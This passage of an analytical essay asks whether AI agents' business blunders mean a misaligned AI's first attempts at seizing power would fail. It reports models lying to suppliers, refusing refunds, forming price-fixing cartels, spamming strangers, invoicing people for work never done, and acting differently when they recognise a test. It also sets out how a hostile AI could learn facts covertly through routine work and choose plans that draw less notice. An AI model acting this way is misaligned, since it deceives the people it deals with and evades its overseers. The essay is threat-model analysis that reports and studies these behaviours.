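The third step is to question the same model outside the shop. An investigator could ask Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran Claudius at the time, roughly what a small tungsten cube costs and whether a shop should check with a supplier before quoting a price for an unfamiliar product. If it advises checking first, it already knew the rule that would have prevented the loss. A newer Claude would not be a valid substitute because it may know more and behave differently.

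Only then is it worth replaying the decision. The investigator would restore the log up to the customer's message, confirm that the unaltered copy often repeats the mistake, and change one thing at a time:

| Change in the replay | Most likely cause if this alone prevents most of the losses |
|---|---|
| A plain line in the stock list gives the cube's cost | The agent lacked or had lost the figure, and the log shows which |
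| The same request arrives on an order form, with no colleagues joining in | Pressure from customers |
| The instructions forbid sales below cost | Eagerness to please, or instructions that left too much open |
| The agent reasons for longer before it replies | It had what it needed and did not put it together |

The investigator should also try the changes in pairs. In the invented example, showing the cost seemed to do almost nothing until the agent was also firm, and the same could be true of Claudius. If a change works for the cubes, the investigator should try it on another unfamiliar product. If Claudius prices tungsten correctly once it has the cost but then sells titanium at a loss, providing the cost corrected one sale without changing the habit behind the mistake.

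Anthropic has not published such a replay, so any verdict must be based on the first steps and what happened later. In the second phase, some kinds of cube made a profit and others still did not. These results came after the price checks and the cost display, but also after Andon Labs bought the engraver. Cheaper lettering can make a cube profitable even if the agent is no better at pricing it.

On this evidence, Claudius seems to have quoted low prices because it didn't check a price that was easy to find, and it probably skipped the check because it was eager to please. Eagerness is also the best explanation for the gift. The cubes it sold after the supplier's bill arrived are harder to classify. Claudius may have ignored the bill, or the bill may have dropped out of its context window before it quoted a price, and telling which would require the log.

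## What each cause implies about whether a hostile AI's first plans would fail

A blunder by today's AI is evidence about a hostile AI, meaning a misaligned AI that tries to take power from people, only if the hostile AI would share the fault that caused it. If Claudius made its mistake with the tungsten cubes because it was eager to please, an AI that wanted the shop's money for itself might not have made it. That AI would still have had to find out prices, remember its orders and reason correctly.

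### The optimist argument and its authors

The optimist argument has four premises:

1. Seizing power requires facts about the world that nobody can work out by thinking alone.
2. A misaligned AI would at first lack some of these facts.
3. Its early plans would therefore fail.
4. People would see the failures and act on them.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, defended the idea behind the first premise in his essay *Thinkism* (2008). He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that nobody could learn how to stop ageing just by reading every paper about it and thinking hard. The papers leave gaps that only experiments can fill, and experiments on cells and patients take time however fast the researcher thinks. Kelly was criticising predictions of sudden technological progress, but the same point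 applies to a plan for seizing power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to the other three premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI improves slowly wherever it must learn from real-world experience, because mistakes there can have serious consequences. They doubt that AI will forecast or persuade much better than trained people who use AI. They also expect organisations to try a system on small jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system with poor judgment should fail while little is at stake.

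Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, gives a reason to doubt that intelligence can make up for missing knowledge. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that humans came to dominate other animals largely by building up knowledge over generations and sharing it, not because each person is so clever. A very intelligent newcomer would not automatically have that kind of power. Grace presents her points as gaps in the usual case for catastrophe, not as proof of safety.

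None of these four writers makes the whole argument, which needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four about a 41% chance of being true. The last premise depends mostly on how closely people watch their AI systems and how they respond to warnings, regardless of why the plan failed.

### How much observation a powerful mind needs

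Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the opposing case in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, a world of people much cleverer than us receives pictures from outside its universe at long intervals. They study each picture for years, work out the physics of the world outside, and eventually outwit the slower-thinking beings there. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

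Kelly and Yudkowsky agree that a powerful mind would need some evidence, but disagree about how much. Kelly thinks a lot of evidence is missing and would be slow to collect, while Yudkowsky thinks people extract very little from the evidence they already have. A language model also starts with much more than the three frames of a falling apple in Yudkowsky's example, because its training text includes the results of past experiments.

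The webcam example works best for general laws. Gravity acts on everything, so almost any film contains evidence of it. The fact that a café has no stove leaves far fewer traces, and nobody could deduce it from physics. A photograph of the kitchen would show it, and a repair bill or a joke in the baristas' Slack channel might too. A more intelligent agent would need fewer of these traces to reach the right conclusion, but it would need at least one.

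Some facts can't be observed until somebody acts, such as how many people would come to a café at seven in the morning if it has never opened that early. A more intelligent agent would estimate the number better, but a trial would probably still be useful.

### When a fact is missing

Blunders caused by not knowing such facts directly support the second premise, since a hostile AI would not know them either. Its plan might depend on how quickly a bank questions an unusual payment, or on whether officials would obey an order they had reason to doubt. Most of the famous shop mistakes give less support, because the agent could have looked the fact up, asked for it or remembered it.

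A plan can succeed even with a real knowledge gap, because some unknown facts have zero regret, in Tang and colleagues' sense. A hostile AI could look for plans that work whether or not the fact holds, rather than plans that depend on a guess. Such robust plans may be slower or less ambitious, but they also give people less to notice.

The AI could also learn many of the facts it needed before acting on its plan, through work it was supposed to do and without any failure that would warn people. For example, a trial of earlier opening hours at a café would look like ordinary business, because that is what it would be. An agent that handles a company's payments sees every day which ones the bank questions.

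This works much less well for events that happen only once. A small trial can't show how a government would respond to an attempt to seize power, or whether other AI systems would help, because a trial big enough to be informative would itself be an attempt. The optimist argument is therefore stronger for plans that depend on facts like these than for plans made up of ordinary steps that an AI can practise at work.

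### When the agent was only being agreeable

Mistakes made to please a customer are the weakest evidence that a hostile AI's first plans would fail. A hostile AI has no reason to sell goods below cost, give refunds nobody is owed or appoint a customer as chairman, unless doing so serves its plan.

However, a misaligned AI might well be as gullible as today's assistants, because it would probably come from the same kind of post-training. Training that rewards agreement makes agreeable responses more likely in general, whatever the model is trying to achieve. An AI could therefore pursue power and still answer a confident message with "You're absolutely right!" If so, a forged memo might stop its plan, much as the journalists' forged board notes suspended the authority of Claudius's supervisor.

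Whether a hostile AI would be gullible probably depends on how it became misaligned. Suppose developers train a model hard for success at business, and it becomes dishonest as a side effect. That training would also penalize giving money away, so the model should become less gullible as it becomes more dangerous. The business training that Anthropic dropped from Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have worked this way. If the bad goal instead comes from raters who reward flattery and false reassurance, the model would probably stay gullible, because nothing in that training would penalize gullibility.

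The optimist also has to explain why an AI that yields to everyone would start a hostile plan at all. A very agreeable model might give up its aims as soon as somebody objected. That would lower the risk, but because of the model's agreeableness rather than any missing knowledge.

### Faults that better systems may outgrow

Poor memory and weak reasoning can ruin a hostile plan as easily as an honest one. An AI that forgets which account holds its money will have trouble whatever the money is for. These faults can carry over to a hostile AI even if it doesn't share a helpful AI's goals or manners, but they may not last.

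Results in the simulated vending business have improved quickly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the models from OpenAI and Google with an average of just over $8,000 when it came out in February 2026. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI outlet 新智元. The top average had doubled in nine months, but it was still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. Petersson, however, told Fortune in June that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agents.

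Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee.

An optimist can reply that the cause doesn't matter, because an early, visible failure warns people whether the misaligned AI lacked a fact, trusted a forged letter or forgot its own plan. This is fair as long as agents remain clumsy. An AI that reasons badly may even be more likely to act too soon, because it misjudges its chances. The most useful warnings might come from ambitious systems that don't know their limits well.

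The usual reply is that developers are working to remove most of these causes. Longer context windows and better notes reduce forgetting, and better training reduces errors and gullibility. Only the need for observation remains as intelligence grows, and it shrinks if Yudkowsky is right about how much a powerful mind can learn from a little evidence. So missing facts could still cause a much more capable AI's first plans to fail, even once clumsiness no longer would.

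Optimists and pessimists can both accept this and still disagree about timing. Optimists expect some misaligned AI to act while AIs still blunder. Pessimists expect weak AIs either not to try or to fail at things too small to alarm anyone, and they expect the first serious attempt to come from a system that knew enough to wait.

### Profit and misconduct in the vending simulation

Vending-Bench can partly test whether eagerness to please is what holds agents back. If it is, models that are willing to lie, refuse refunds and pressure their rivals should earn more. Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance, so misconduct serves the assigned goal rather than a secret goal of the agent's own. The results still show what happens when a model puts winning ahead of being nice.

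Results from the Claude Opus models seem to confirm the prediction. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, though it had also been buying from competitors. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about the models, the lie got it a 40% price cut. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. Opus 4.7 behaved similarly and earned more, and Opus 5 set another record in July.

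In one run, Opus 5.5 saved money by lying to a supplier. It was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its current supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, saving it 26% on every can. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so ordinary forgetting is not counted as lying.

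The wider record is much messier. The table combines Andon Labs' published balances and descriptions with Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and the two November results from 新智元. The balances come from agents working alone, while the price-fixing happened in the arena, where several agents compete.

| Model | Average balance | Honest with suppliers? | Fixed prices with rivals? |
|---|---:|---|---|
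| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Yes | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Yes | No |
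| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 to $5,787 | Yes | Sometimes |

The models that lied earned between $8,018 and $14,428. Of the models that didn't lie, one earned the least in the table, and another, GPT-6 Astra, earned more than any model that lied. Lying can lower a price, but a model can evidently do well without it.

Price-fixing cannot explain the record balances, because an agent working alone has no rivals to fix prices with. Opus 5's record average was only $245 above that of Opus 4.7, with a margin of error of about $2,100, so the two models may be equally good.

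Claude Fable 5 is the clearest counterexample. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five arena games, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the arena.

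Niceness to rivals did not hold Fable 5 back, so its weak results must have had another cause. This slightly supports the view that a hostile AI's first plans would fail, since an AI can stop being nice and still be mediocre at business. But the argument for that view depends on a different kind of failure from low profit. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs suggests, though it calls the idea speculative, that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does.

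The arena contests give another reason to doubt that ruthlessness is profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol won the July contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 made about $3,200. Opus 5 set its $11,182 record working alone. TechFeed distinguishes the two tests, but TechRepublic presents the record as the result of a competition.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Opus 5 also paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the second figure covers the same six games, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or around 1.5% of a typical winning balance. Generosity to customers therefore cost the winner very little. Buying stock cheaply and keeping the machine full probably mattered much more.

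GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in the arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described GPT-5.5's tactics as "clean". Altman has an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs also found that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

Results from the newest models do not settle the matter. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for, and it earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, earned even more without lying, so GPT-6 Sol's higher earnings are not clear evidence that dishonesty pays. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. A model can lose one kind of restraint and keep another, so "eager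 to please" and "ruthless" are not two ends of a single scale.

### What a test can show when the model recognises it

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that its vending machine was a test, according to 新智元. It recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a number describing how demand responds to price. It interpreted a supplier going out of business as a trap and a customer's complaint as part of the test.

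It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But its caution was expensive. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly, paid about 40% more for the same goods and finished twelfth. Andon Labs thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of this, and the model also had trouble keeping track of what had happened.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer who was only part of the simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought it might be punished under the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than a short-term gain. So the same misconduct might be more or less common in a simulation than in real life, depending on the model.

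Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for the latest models. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed.

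A simulation can show what a model is able to do even if the model recognises the simulation. A model that stays organised through thousands of messages is able to do so, and one that invents a convincing quote is able to deceive. The simulation cannot establish how often the model would behave this way with real people. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or may have changed its behaviour after recognising the test.

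The vending test is also a poor test of the premise about missing facts. Its designers wrote all the rules, described them publicly and made them simple enough for software to run. A model that has read the paper already knows things about its customers that a real shopkeeper would need months to learn. Misconduct is also safer in the test than in a real shop, because agents could report one another to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

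### Misconduct with real money

Outside the simulation, misconduct has met more resistance. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails to strangers that its email providers blocked them. It then invoiced people for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent so much spam that one recipient complained in public. After 72 hours, the agents had billed strangers $12,431 and earned nothing.

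An earlier trial went much the same way. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours trying to promote an existing phone app. The app gained five users and earned no revenue. Bottleneck Labs was impressed by the model's programming, but the model spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

These failures were early and visible, as the optimist predicts, but missing knowledge is a poor explanation for them. Most people know that providers block spammers and that people don't pay strangers for work they never ordered, and the models could almost certainly have produced both facts if prompted. Bad judgment is a better explanation, so the failures are stronger evidence that today's agents are clumsy than that any newcomer must fail.

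At the end of November, Andon Labs ran a fairer test of missing facts, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and sell to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 companies lost money, $2,742 in total.

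| Model | Sales | Average loss per company |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Only a trial can show whether anyone wants same-day printed funeral programmes, and much of the money went on advertising to find out. In that sense the losses support the second premise. But a new human business would often lose money in its first three days too, and no human team took part. The only comparison with people is that 1.7% of the visitors who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, against about 4% for a typical human-run business.

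These losses also probably don't count as failed plans. Fable 5.2 lost about $200 per company but learned which of its ideas attracted buyers, and it could use that knowledge next time. A hostile AI that lacked facts could also learn from small losses without alarming anyone. Astra lost the least because it barely tried. It read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away customers it could have served, which is a fault of reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge.

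Gemini 4 Neon provides some evidence that a misaligned AI may stay gullible. It twice entered invented dates of birth on sign-up forms, which Fable 5.2 refused to do, and it cheerfully promised customers things it did not yet have. So the same agent can be both willing to deceive and eager to please. However, Neon was not hostile, and nobody tried to talk it out of a goal it cared about.

### Sorting a hundred blunders

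An invented example shows how much depends on the cause. Suppose investigators collect 100 serious blunders by today's agents and assign one main cause to each. They then estimate, for each cause, the chance that a hostile AI would have the same fault:

blunders that carry over = sum over causes of (number of blunders × chance that the fault carries over)

Two teams sort the same 100 cases differently.

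| Cause | First team | Second team | Chance of carrying over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing facts | 50 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Eagerness to please | 20 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Limited memory | 10 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Weak reasoning | 20 | 25 | 0.4 |

For the first team, 45 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 60 blunders carry over to a hostile AI. For the second, 9 + 10 + 4.5 + 10 = 33.5 do. The agents behaved the same way in both cases, but the first team has almost twice as much reason to expect a hostile AI to blunder.

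The chances in the last column are guesses, and changing them can matter as much as re-sorting the cases:

| Assumption | First team | Second team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chances as above | 60 | 33.5 |
| Gullibility mostly survives (eagerness rises to 0.7) | 70 | 58.5 |
| Better systems (memory and reasoning fall to 0.05) | 50.5 | 21 |
| Better systems that also need little observation (missing facts fall to 0.3) | 20.5 | 15 |

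If a hostile AI is still gullible, the teams disagree much less, because blunders caused by eagerness to help would carry over nearly as much as those caused by missing knowledge. They disagree most if memory and reasoning improve but the AI still needs observation. On Yudkowsky's view (the last row), both teams should expect few of today's blunders to carry over.

These totals are not yet chances of failure, because a plan has many steps and one serious mistake may be enough to ruin it. Suppose a present-day agent would make five such mistakes, on average, in a plan of a certain length. If mistakes happen independently,

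chance that the plan fails = 1 − exp(−5 × share of blunders that carry over)

With the original chances, the first team's plan fails 95% of the time and the second team's fails 81% of the time. This is some comfort to the optimist, since a long plan usually fails even if two thirds of today's blunders disappear. With better systems, those figures are 92% and 65%, so the cause of the blunders matters more as agents improve.

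The failure rates fall much further if the AI can repair its mistakes. An AI that catches nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm would fail only 26% of the time by the first team's count and 15% by the second's. Repair may be much harder during an attempt to seize power than in a shop, because the first mistake could alert people who can stop the AI.

The published shop mistakes look more like the second team's list, since few of them involved a fact that the agent could not have obtained. But they are not a random sample, because newspapers are more likely to report the free tungsten cube or the eggs for a kitchen without a stove than a flavour of crisps that sold slightly worse than expected. Small losses like this often come from not knowing what customers want, so a full count of an agent's mistakes might include many more caused by missing facts than the published ones do.
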